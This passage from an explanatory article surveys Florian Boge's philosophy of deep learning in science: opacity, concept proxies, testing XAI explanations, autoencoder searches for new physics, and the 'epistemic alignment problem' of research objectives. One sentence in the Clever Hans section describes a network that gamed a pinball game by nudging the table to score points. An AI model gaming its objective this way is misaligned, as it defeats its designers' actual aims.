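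Søgaard also objects that other large learning systems are opaque in the same way, so neural networks are not unique. Boge later allowed that his points may apply to any system that combines complex learning with a sufficiently general function. This concession does little to weaken his argument, since the problem for science would be the same.

### Does opacity limit understanding?

Sullivan's best-known argument is that opacity itself does not stop scientists from understanding the world with a model. They can use a program that calculates factorials without knowing how it was written, and they can run Schelling's model on a computer or on a checkerboard. Their understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Boge largely accepts this for h-opacity but not for w-opacity, because the unknown features that make a network succeed are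 also the best clues to the mechanism. In a text for a 2025 yearbook on the philosophy of technology, he wrote that Sullivan's view "does not go far enough".

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reject more of Sullivan's argument. They argue that not knowing how a factorial program is implemented is harmless because everyone knows which function it computes, but nobody has a comparably short description of the function that recognizes handwritten digits. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, far too many to check. As long as scientists don't know which features a network uses, it may be succeeding through accidental correlations, in which case they can't use it to explain anything. Räz and Beisbart do agree with Sullivan that networks can provide weaker kinds of understanding, such as knowing which things tend to occur together.

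Most of the ignorance they describe is w-opacity, so their argument supports Boge. It also shows that Sullivan's contrast is less sharp than it looks. Evidence that a network uses the shape of a tumour rather than a mark on the X-ray would reduce both the network's opacity and the uncertainty about its link to the disease.

### When discovery may outrun understanding

In the studies by Baldi and Chang, physicists could recognize what the network had found because they knew the answer in advance. Boge's worry is about cases in which nobody does. He gives four conditions that together make it likely that scientists will discover something they can't understand:

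1. They are exploring, without much guidance from theory.
2. They use unsupervised learning, which means that the training data carry no labels saying what each item is.
3. The network predicts something unexpected.
4. Understanding it requires a radical change of concepts.

Labels matter because they contain scientists' ideas. A physicist who labels simulated collisions as "signal" already has a theory of what the signal is, and can use that theory to interpret the network's success. A network trained without labels may find things that no theory predicts, but physicists will have more difficulty interpreting them.

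Boge thinks particle physics may be entering an exploratory phase, since the Standard Model leaves out gravity and dark matter and experiments have ruled out many of its favoured extensions. New concepts can take a long time to form in such phases. Michael Faraday took about two decades to fully develop the idea of magnetic lines of force. If a discovery doesn't fit into quantum field theory at all, physicists could easily misinterpret it by relying on their existing concepts.

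Much of the difficulty comes from the fourth condition, since a discovery that requires new concepts is hard to understand however people make it. Spectral lines puzzled physicists for decades before Niels Bohr explained them with his model of the atom. But Bohr had the Rydberg formula, a short equation for the pattern in the lines. With a w-opaque network, scientists might have the predictions without being able to state the pattern.

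In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) argues that philosophers are too pessimistic about opacity. He says that opacity matters when scientists treat a network's output as a finding that needs justification, but that they often use the output only as a guide to a finding they justify in another way.

One of his examples is from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric quantities, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Three of the quantities contributed most to its success. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured a relation between it and the signature. They corrected the conjecture after finding counterexamples, then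 proved it without referring to the network.

His other example is predicting where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. Researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not considered these quantities relevant.

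Duede is right that opacity needn't weaken the justification of such results. But Boge asks how scientists come to understand a discovery, and both groups could understand theirs because they already had the right quantities to compare with the network. The knot theorists did form a new concept, which counts against any general pessimism, but they made it from three familiar quantities.

Doboszewski and Elder make a similar case about trust, arguing that astronomers could use opaque networks to turn radio data into images of black holes, provided that other methods independently check the results. Doboszewski and Elder see a greater danger in the simulations of hot plasma on which astronomers may train the networks, because those simulations are themselves partly opaque. Independent checks could also confirm that a discovery made under Boge's four conditions was real, though scientists still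 wouldn't know what they had discovered.

### Functional concept proxies

By 2024, Boge considered his earlier challenge "overly specific" about the conditions and too vague about how networks relate to concepts. Boge therefore introduced the functional concept proxy, a part of a network that is not a concept but plays the same causal role as one in every task within some set. It fails to play that role in at least one task outside that set.

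Boge uses a modest notion of a concept, which some animals could satisfy. A grey parrot called Alex could say whether two objects were the same or different in colour or shape, even when he had never seen them before. Philosophers have argued that the best explanation is that Alex had a small web of connected ideas, in which a colour contrasts with other colours and combines with different shapes. Concepts in this sense are fairly stable, but whoever has them can revise and enrich them.

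The main evidence that networks develop something similar comes from Bau and colleagues (2018), who studied a network that generates pictures. They found units whose activity matched the trees in its pictures. The more of these units they set to zero, the fewer trees remained, so the units helped to cause the trees.

Bau and colleagues also found units that produced flaws, such as greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms. Boge treats these flaws as evidence that the network lacked real concepts. Nobody who has the concept of a bed thinks that smudges belong in bedrooms, so he infers that the network had learned only which patterns of pixels tend to occur together.

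This inference seems too quick. Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by switching off the units that made the smudges, which suggests that the network could produce beds without those units. A person who sees spots during a migraine doesn't lose the concept of a bed. The smudges show that some units have no sensible meaning, but they aren't enough to show that the "tree" units have none.

Boge's other evidence is that networks fail in ways that people don't. In a famous example, a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after researchers added noise too faint for people to see. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who thinks networks do form something like concepts, points to experiments in which people could predict the wrong labels networks would choose. A network also has to pick from a fixed list of labels, so its errors may look stranger than they are. Boge replies that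 these experiments covered only some of the images that fool networks. Simulated snow, for example, can fool a network, and heavier snow isn't always more likely to do so.

### The Actually Smart Hans Problem

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed for the wrong reasons. One network got excellent scores at a pinball video game by nudging the virtual table so that the ball kept passing over a high-scoring switch, though nudging a real table that way would have ended the game.

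In the opposite case, the Actually Smart Hans Problem, a network succeeds because of real features that also hold for new data, but no human has a concept for them. Scientists then can't say why the network succeeds or build a theory of their own from it. This version of the problem doesn't require unsupervised learning or an exploratory phase.

A study by Iten and colleagues (2020) shows how close researchers have come to reading concepts from a network. Their network, SciNet, had to compress data about a simulated pendulum into three units and then predict its motion. One unit's activity tracked the damping and another's tracked the spring constant, while the third was hardly active. Boge points out that this was easy to see only because Iten and colleagues knew which quantities to plot. They hoped that such networks might eventually suggest new formulations of quantum mechanics, but nobody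 would know in advance which quantities those formulations involved.

Boge argued in 2021 that networks couldn't put the features they had found into words. Language models now write fluent explanations, so this is no longer true of networks in general. In the 2024 paper, he considered the step-by-step reasoning of Google's language model PaLM, but suspected that the published examples were hand-picked. He expected a network's account of features beyond human grasp to look like nonsense. He also wrote that systems combining text with other kinds of input would make it much easier to defend the claim that networks have concepts. Such systems are now common, so by his own standard the case that networks have real concepts is stronger than when he wrote.

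But fluent language alone doesn't solve the problem, because an explanation can be clear and plausible without describing the features that produced the prediction. A network trained on particle collisions also doesn't produce language, so a language model would have to infer what that network had learned, much as a human researcher would.

Interpretability research has better tools for this than it had in 2021. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to test whether a network's activity contains information about a given feature. Activation patching replaces part of that activity to see how the output changes. Kieval objects that these methods primarily explain the network rather than the phenomenon it predicts. They can still provide the clue that leads to an explanation of the phenomenon, as a similar analysis did for the knot theorists. But a probe tests for a feature that somebody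 has already thought of, so it is least useful when scientists have no concept of the feature.

None of the discoveries in this debate meets all four of Boge's conditions. The aftershock network learned from labelled data, and known quantities explained its predictions. The same is true of a network that helped astronomers find four new pulsars, a familiar kind of star. A network trained without labels on the text of scientific papers picked out materials that researchers later found to be thermoelectric (able to turn heat into electricity), but scientists already knew what a thermoelectric material was.

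## Dortmund since 2023: the research group, explainable AI and epistemic alignment

When Boge became a junior professor at TU Dortmund in April 2023, he also started a research group on the questions his LHC work had raised. The DFG had awarded him 1.35 million euros for it in December 2022 through its Emmy Noether Programme, as the philosophy news site Daily Nous reported in *€1.35 Million Grant for Philosophical Project on AI & Scientific Understanding*. The programme lets researchers qualify for a full professorship by leading an independent group for six years. About 700,000 euros was for the first three years, and the rest depended on the success of that period.

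The group is called "UDNN: Scientific Understanding and Deep Neural Networks". According to the DFG's *UDNN* page, one of its main questions is whether unexplained successes of neural networks will shift the goal of science from understanding to pure prediction. The group also studies when explanations of AI systems succeed and whether networks can provide understanding without explanation, according to TU Dortmund's *Scientific Understanding and Deep Neural Networks* page. Its members include Annika Schuster, who has written about protein folding, and Frauke Stoll, who has given many talks on neural networks in particle physics. Boge also belongs to the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, a federally funded research centre that TU Dortmund co-hosts. He is planning a book, *Machine Learning and the Progress of Science*, with Cambridge University Press.

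### Explanations that could turn out wrong

Explainable AI (XAI) develops methods meant to show why an AI system gives particular outputs. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) ask when these methods can help explain the world and not just the system. Axel Mosig works at the Center for Protein Diagnostics in Bochum, and most of the paper's examples come from medicine and biology.

They use the history of scurvy to show why explanation matters. The naval surgeon James Lind found that lemons cured the disease, and from 1797 the British navy gave every sailor a daily ration, but the remedy kept failing for more than a century. Some ships carried juice that had lost its effect through boiling or storage in copper, and others carried West Indian limes instead of Mediterranean lemons. Nobody could explain the failures until chemists identified vitamin C, a discovery that also led to a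 cheap synthetic remedy.

Boge and Mosig distinguish a narrow and a broad sense of XAI. In the narrow sense, XAI explains how a network works. In the broad sense, it also includes methods that identify which information in the data makes the network succeed, such as the "planing" of collision data. Only these additional methods can lead to an explanation of the world, and even then scientists have to combine the output with what they already know to form a hypothesis. Boge and Mosig require the hypothesis to predict something new that scientists can check with evidence beyond the data used to train and test the network. Otherwise it may be a "just-so story", like an evolutionary story that someone could invent for any animal trait.

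To say what makes a good test, they borrow a measure of explanatory power from Jonah Schupbach, whose account of robustness Boge had used for simulations. For a hypothesis H and a new piece of evidence E, it is

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)],

with all earlier evidence taken for granted. If H has a probability of 0.8 when E occurs and 0.1 when it doesn't, the explanatory power is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A value of 1 means that H explains E perfectly, and −1 means that H would perfectly explain its absence. The ideal test is one where H scores close to 1 and its rival close to −1. Robert Brown carried out such a test after he saw pollen grains dancing in water. A life force in the pollen could explain the motion, but when he tried lifeless particles they danced too.

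One of Boge and Mosig's cases doesn't provide a test. Some tumours have a defect in DNA repair called microsatellite instability, which helps doctors predict whether immune therapy will work. Wagner and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognize these tumours in tissue images, and produced heatmaps showing which regions mattered most to its answer. One heatmap highlighted areas rich in mucus, which pathologists already connected with the defect. The obvious explanation is that the network detects effects of the known mechanism. But the researchers needed their knowledge of that mechanism to interpret the heatmap, so they couldn't also use the heatmap to test it. The heatmap would have suggested a new test only if it had highlighted something the accepted mechanism didn't include.

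A study of drug molecules by Feldmann and colleagues (2021) does better. They trained models to distinguish compounds that act on two particular targets in the body from compounds that act on only one. They then calculated Shapley values, which measure a feature's contribution to a prediction by comparing predictions with and without it. In several compounds, the most important atoms together formed caffeine, which suggested that the caffeine structure causes the double effect. The researchers searched the literature and found a 2008 study of different caffeine-based molecules that also acted on two targets.

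Boge and Mosig conclude that a connection with caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left. This conclusion seems too strong, since finding more caffeine-based molecules with the double effect doesn't show what similar molecules without caffeine would do. The original data included a few single-target compounds that contained caffeine, and the models misclassified almost all of them. Those errors are good evidence that the models relied on caffeine, but they also suggest that caffeine isn't always enough for the double effect. Boge and Mosig describe a better test, which would compare a diverse group of chemicals containing caffeine with a control group.

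### When explanations agree

Before scientists test a hypothesis about the world, they may want to know whether an XAI method has described the network correctly. Usually they have nothing to check it against, because nobody knows independently what the network did. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, therefore turn to robustness, as Boge had done with simulations at the LHC. They set two requirements:

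- **Explanation method robustness:** a single method must give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different cases.
- **Explanatory robustness:** different methods with the same purpose must give matching explanations of the same case, but not of clearly different cases.

For individual predictions, the first half of the requirement on a single method has the form

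if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ.

Here z₁ and z₂ are two inputs with their outputs, X gives the explanation of each, and d′ and d measure the distances between cases and between explanations. Researchers choose the tolerances ε and δ to suit the context. The requirement has a second half because a method that always gave the same explanation would satisfy the first.

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network, have failed both halves of that requirement. In one study, most types of map looked strikingly similar for trained networks and for untrained networks of the same design, whose weights were still random. Such maps could hardly show what the trained networks had learned. In another study, adding a constant to the input data changed several types of map but not the network's prediction. Explanations also fail the requirement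 that different methods agree. In some studies, SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, rarely agreed with LIME, which imitates a network near one input with a simpler model.

A correct explanation method could fail the requirement that similar networks receive similar explanations. Schuster and Boge suggest judging how similar two networks are by comparing the probabilities they output. But one network might recognize cows by their shape and another by the grass around them, and their outputs on ordinary photographs could be almost identical. A correct method would then give different explanations for the two networks. Schuster and Boge allow that researchers may sometimes also have to consider the networks' architecture, but these two networks could have the same architecture too.

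They present their requirements as necessary for trust, not as proof that an explanation is right. The studies they cite show only that failing the requirements counts against an explanation. Researchers still have to find out how often explanations that meet the requirements are correct, ideally in cases where they already know the right explanation.

### Searching for new physics without a theory

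Boge has also worked with Henk de Regt, a philosopher at Radboud University in Nijmegen known for a theory of scientific understanding. On de Regt's theory, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One sign that a theory is intelligible to scientists is that they can see roughly what it implies without an exact calculation. Someone who understands the kinetic theory of gases, for example, can see that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder. Boge and de Regt note in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics* that a neural network seems to offer no intelligible theory.

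This account closely connects scientific understanding with the abilities of particular scientists. Boge, Schuster and Stoll separate the two in *Disentangling Scientific and Scientists' Understanding* (2026).

Boge and de Regt also discuss why people might find a network's discoveries hard to grasp. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) built a set of training images without any of the features that stay useful when an image changes slightly. A network trained on these images still did very well on ordinary ones. It had used fragile patterns that people don't notice but that hold across different sets of data. Boge and de Regt compare such patterns to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", a property that things have if they are green and observed before a certain date, or otherwise blue. Grue seems an absurd category to us, but a science that used unnatural categories might predict better.

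Physicists who search without a favoured theory can use an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. They train it on images of jets, the cones of particles that quarks and gluons produce. Its middle layer is very small, so the network has to compress each image and rebuild it from a few numbers. If it later rebuilds an image badly, the image may show something new.

The first results were promising. Physicists treated jets from top quarks as the unknown phenomenon and other simulated jets as the ordinary background. In one study, the autoencoder still detected the top jets when they made up to 10 per cent of its training data.

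Finke and colleagues (2021) then reversed the task, training an autoencoder on top jets and testing whether it could detect ordinary ones. It did worse than random choice. Top jets have more structure and more bright pixels, and an autoencoder that can rebuild them can also rebuild simpler images, so it didn't identify the ordinary jets as anomalies. The earlier autoencoders had probably been detecting complicated images rather than unfamiliar ones.

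Michael Krämer, who co-led Boge's former LHC project, co-authored that study. With Boge and Christian Zeitnitz, he drew out its philosophical consequences in *Deep Learning Discovery Algorithms in High-Energy Physics* (2026). In Boge and de Regt's summary of the argument, a search that assumes little about the new physics tends to become unreliable when the data change. Physicists can make it more reliable by deciding what sort of anomaly they expect, but then they depend on theory again. Another group found that the best way to train an autoencoder and score its errors varied with the type of anomaly. Even choosing the size of the middle layer involves a guess, because a complex anomaly may require a larger layer, but a network without a narrow middle layer could copy every image.

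This result makes Boge's earlier worry less urgent. In 2021, he warned that exploratory research with unsupervised learning might lead to discoveries nobody could understand. If reliable searches need theoretical expectations, physicists will usually have some idea of what they have found. Boge and de Regt accept this and consider a combination of theory and machine learning the more realistic route to discovery.

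### The epistemic alignment problem

The autoencoder is one of two main examples in Boge's *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, a paper that the Philosophy of Science Association accepted for its November 2026 meeting. The title adapts a phrase from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose value alignment problem is the problem of making the objectives people give AI systems match human values. A system may pursue its objective extremely well and still do harm because the objective was slightly wrong.

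Boge argues that scientists have a similar problem. When they train a network, they give it an objective in the form of a loss function, and this objective has to match the aim of their research. He adds that misalignment can have other causes, such as biased data. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, inherited racial bias from past court decisions.

Boge needs an account of the values of research to say what it is meant to achieve. Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as values. But nobody thinks the predictions of DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold2 are less likely to be true because the model is complicated and does only one thing. Boge therefore uses a distinction from the epistemologist Duncan Pritchard. Something has final epistemic value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if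 it is worth having because it leads to something else. Boge's candidates for final values in science are truth, knowledge and understanding. He treats the rest, including accurate prediction, as instrumental.

The final value that has priority depends on the research. A search for a new particle is complete when physicists know the particle exists, whereas research into why something happens is complete only when they understand why. The epistemic alignment problem is to match the objective given to a research AI to the final value that has priority in its research. Boge distinguishes two levels of failure.

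At level one, researchers knowingly train a system for something of instrumental value instead. His example is AlphaFold2, which works out the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Experiments had established about 300,000 structures, and AI has added predictions for more than 200 million, according to Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*. But the protein folding problem has three parts:

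1. Which forces determine the folded structure?
2. How does the protein reach it so quickly?
3. How can scientists work out the structure from the sequence?

AlphaFold2 answers only the third question. It uses evolutionary information to build a map of the protein's geometry and turns this map into a structure. The main part of its loss function measures how far the predicted atoms are from their true positions. The other parts reward correct geometry or the recovery of evolutionary information, and no part rewards a correct account of how the protein folds.

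Boge gives three reasons not to worry much about this. First, AlphaFold2 has produced knowledge, which is valuable in itself. Second, the third question is purely about prediction, so the system is well aligned with that narrower project. Third, AlphaFold2 may have learned something about the mechanism. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) gave it a decoy structure and a single protein sequence at a time, without the related sequences it normally uses. Its confidence closely matched how similar the decoy was to the real protein. They concluded that it had learned an energy function, which scores how likely a protein is to take a given shape. Extracting that function could give scientists a clue to the mechanism, though not the mechanism itself.

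At level two, researchers don't realize that the objective is wrong. The physicists who used autoencoders wanted to know about new phenomena, but they trained the network to minimize the average squared error of its pixels. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the network gets both wrong by 10 per cent. The errors are 0.09 and 0.01, so their squares are 0.0081 and 0.0001, and the bright pixel adds 81 times as much to the total. Training therefore mainly reduces the errors on bright pixels, even if the faint ones contain the sign of new physics. The early successes made it look as if the autoencoder could recognize unfamiliar phenomena, and Boge fears that such an illusion could mislead a field for a long time.

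### Is only level two worrying?

Boge concludes that only level two should truly worry us. It is reasonable to treat level two as worse, since people who know what their system leaves out can look for it in some other way. But they will do so only if they want to. A field could repeatedly and knowingly choose prediction over understanding because prediction is faster and wins prizes, and eventually few people might still be working on mechanisms. Boge's group set out to investigate this shift in the goals of science, which would be a level-one problem throughout.

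His reasons for not worrying are also mostly about AlphaFold2. Another system might predict well without having learned anything about a mechanism. The appeal to a narrower project is too broad, because it would also excuse the autoencoder, which works very well for someone who only wants to pick out top jets from simpler ones.

The difference between level one and level two lies in what researchers know, not in the systems themselves. After Finke and colleagues published their results, a physicist using the same autoencoder with the same loss function would have known about the problem. The misalignment would then be at level one, even though the network would be just as bad at finding new physics. Level two is dangerous because researchers are unaware of the misalignment, and the remedy is to test systems in conditions where the objective and the real aim diverge. Finke and colleagues did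 this by swapping two sets of simulated jets. Such a test is much harder to design when nobody knows what the new phenomenon might look like.

Changing the loss function may not be enough either. Finke and colleagues smeared out individual bright pixels to make the network focus on them less, with little success. Boge sensibly advises choosing objectives as carefully in science as where the social stakes are high, but this example shows that the data and the network's design need the same care.

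### Views on AI and its risks

Boge takes a measured view of AI. In *Understanding Artificial Intelligence from a Philosophical Perspective*, TU Dortmund's announcement of his group, he said that neural networks could already do more than humans in some cases. He compared AI to a map that can guide researchers through unfamiliar terrain, but warned them not to "simply continue blindly" because of its breakthroughs.

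He is more sceptical about machine minds. In his work on functional concept proxies, he argues that parts of a network can function as concepts without being concepts. With de Regt, he wrote as if networks had concepts, but only to set the question aside. He has since given the talk "Inside the Chinese Library: Why There Still is no Strong Claim to Strong AI" on Rhodes in November 2025 and in Düsseldorf in May 2026, according to TU Dortmund's *Project-Related Publications* page. "Strong AI" is John Searle's name for the view that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Searle argued against it by imagining a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rules for manipulating the symbols. The person gives good answers without understanding them.

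Boge has written little about the dangers of AI to society. His paper with Schuster opens with the fear that deep learning in high-stakes settings carries underestimated and even catastrophic risks, citing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but then deals only with how to judge explanations. In the paper on epistemic alignment, he notes that Russell was mainly concerned with future catastrophes, but he concentrates on misalignment that already exists. He examines the harm to research when scientists believe that a system is searching for new physics but it is actually picking out bright pixels.
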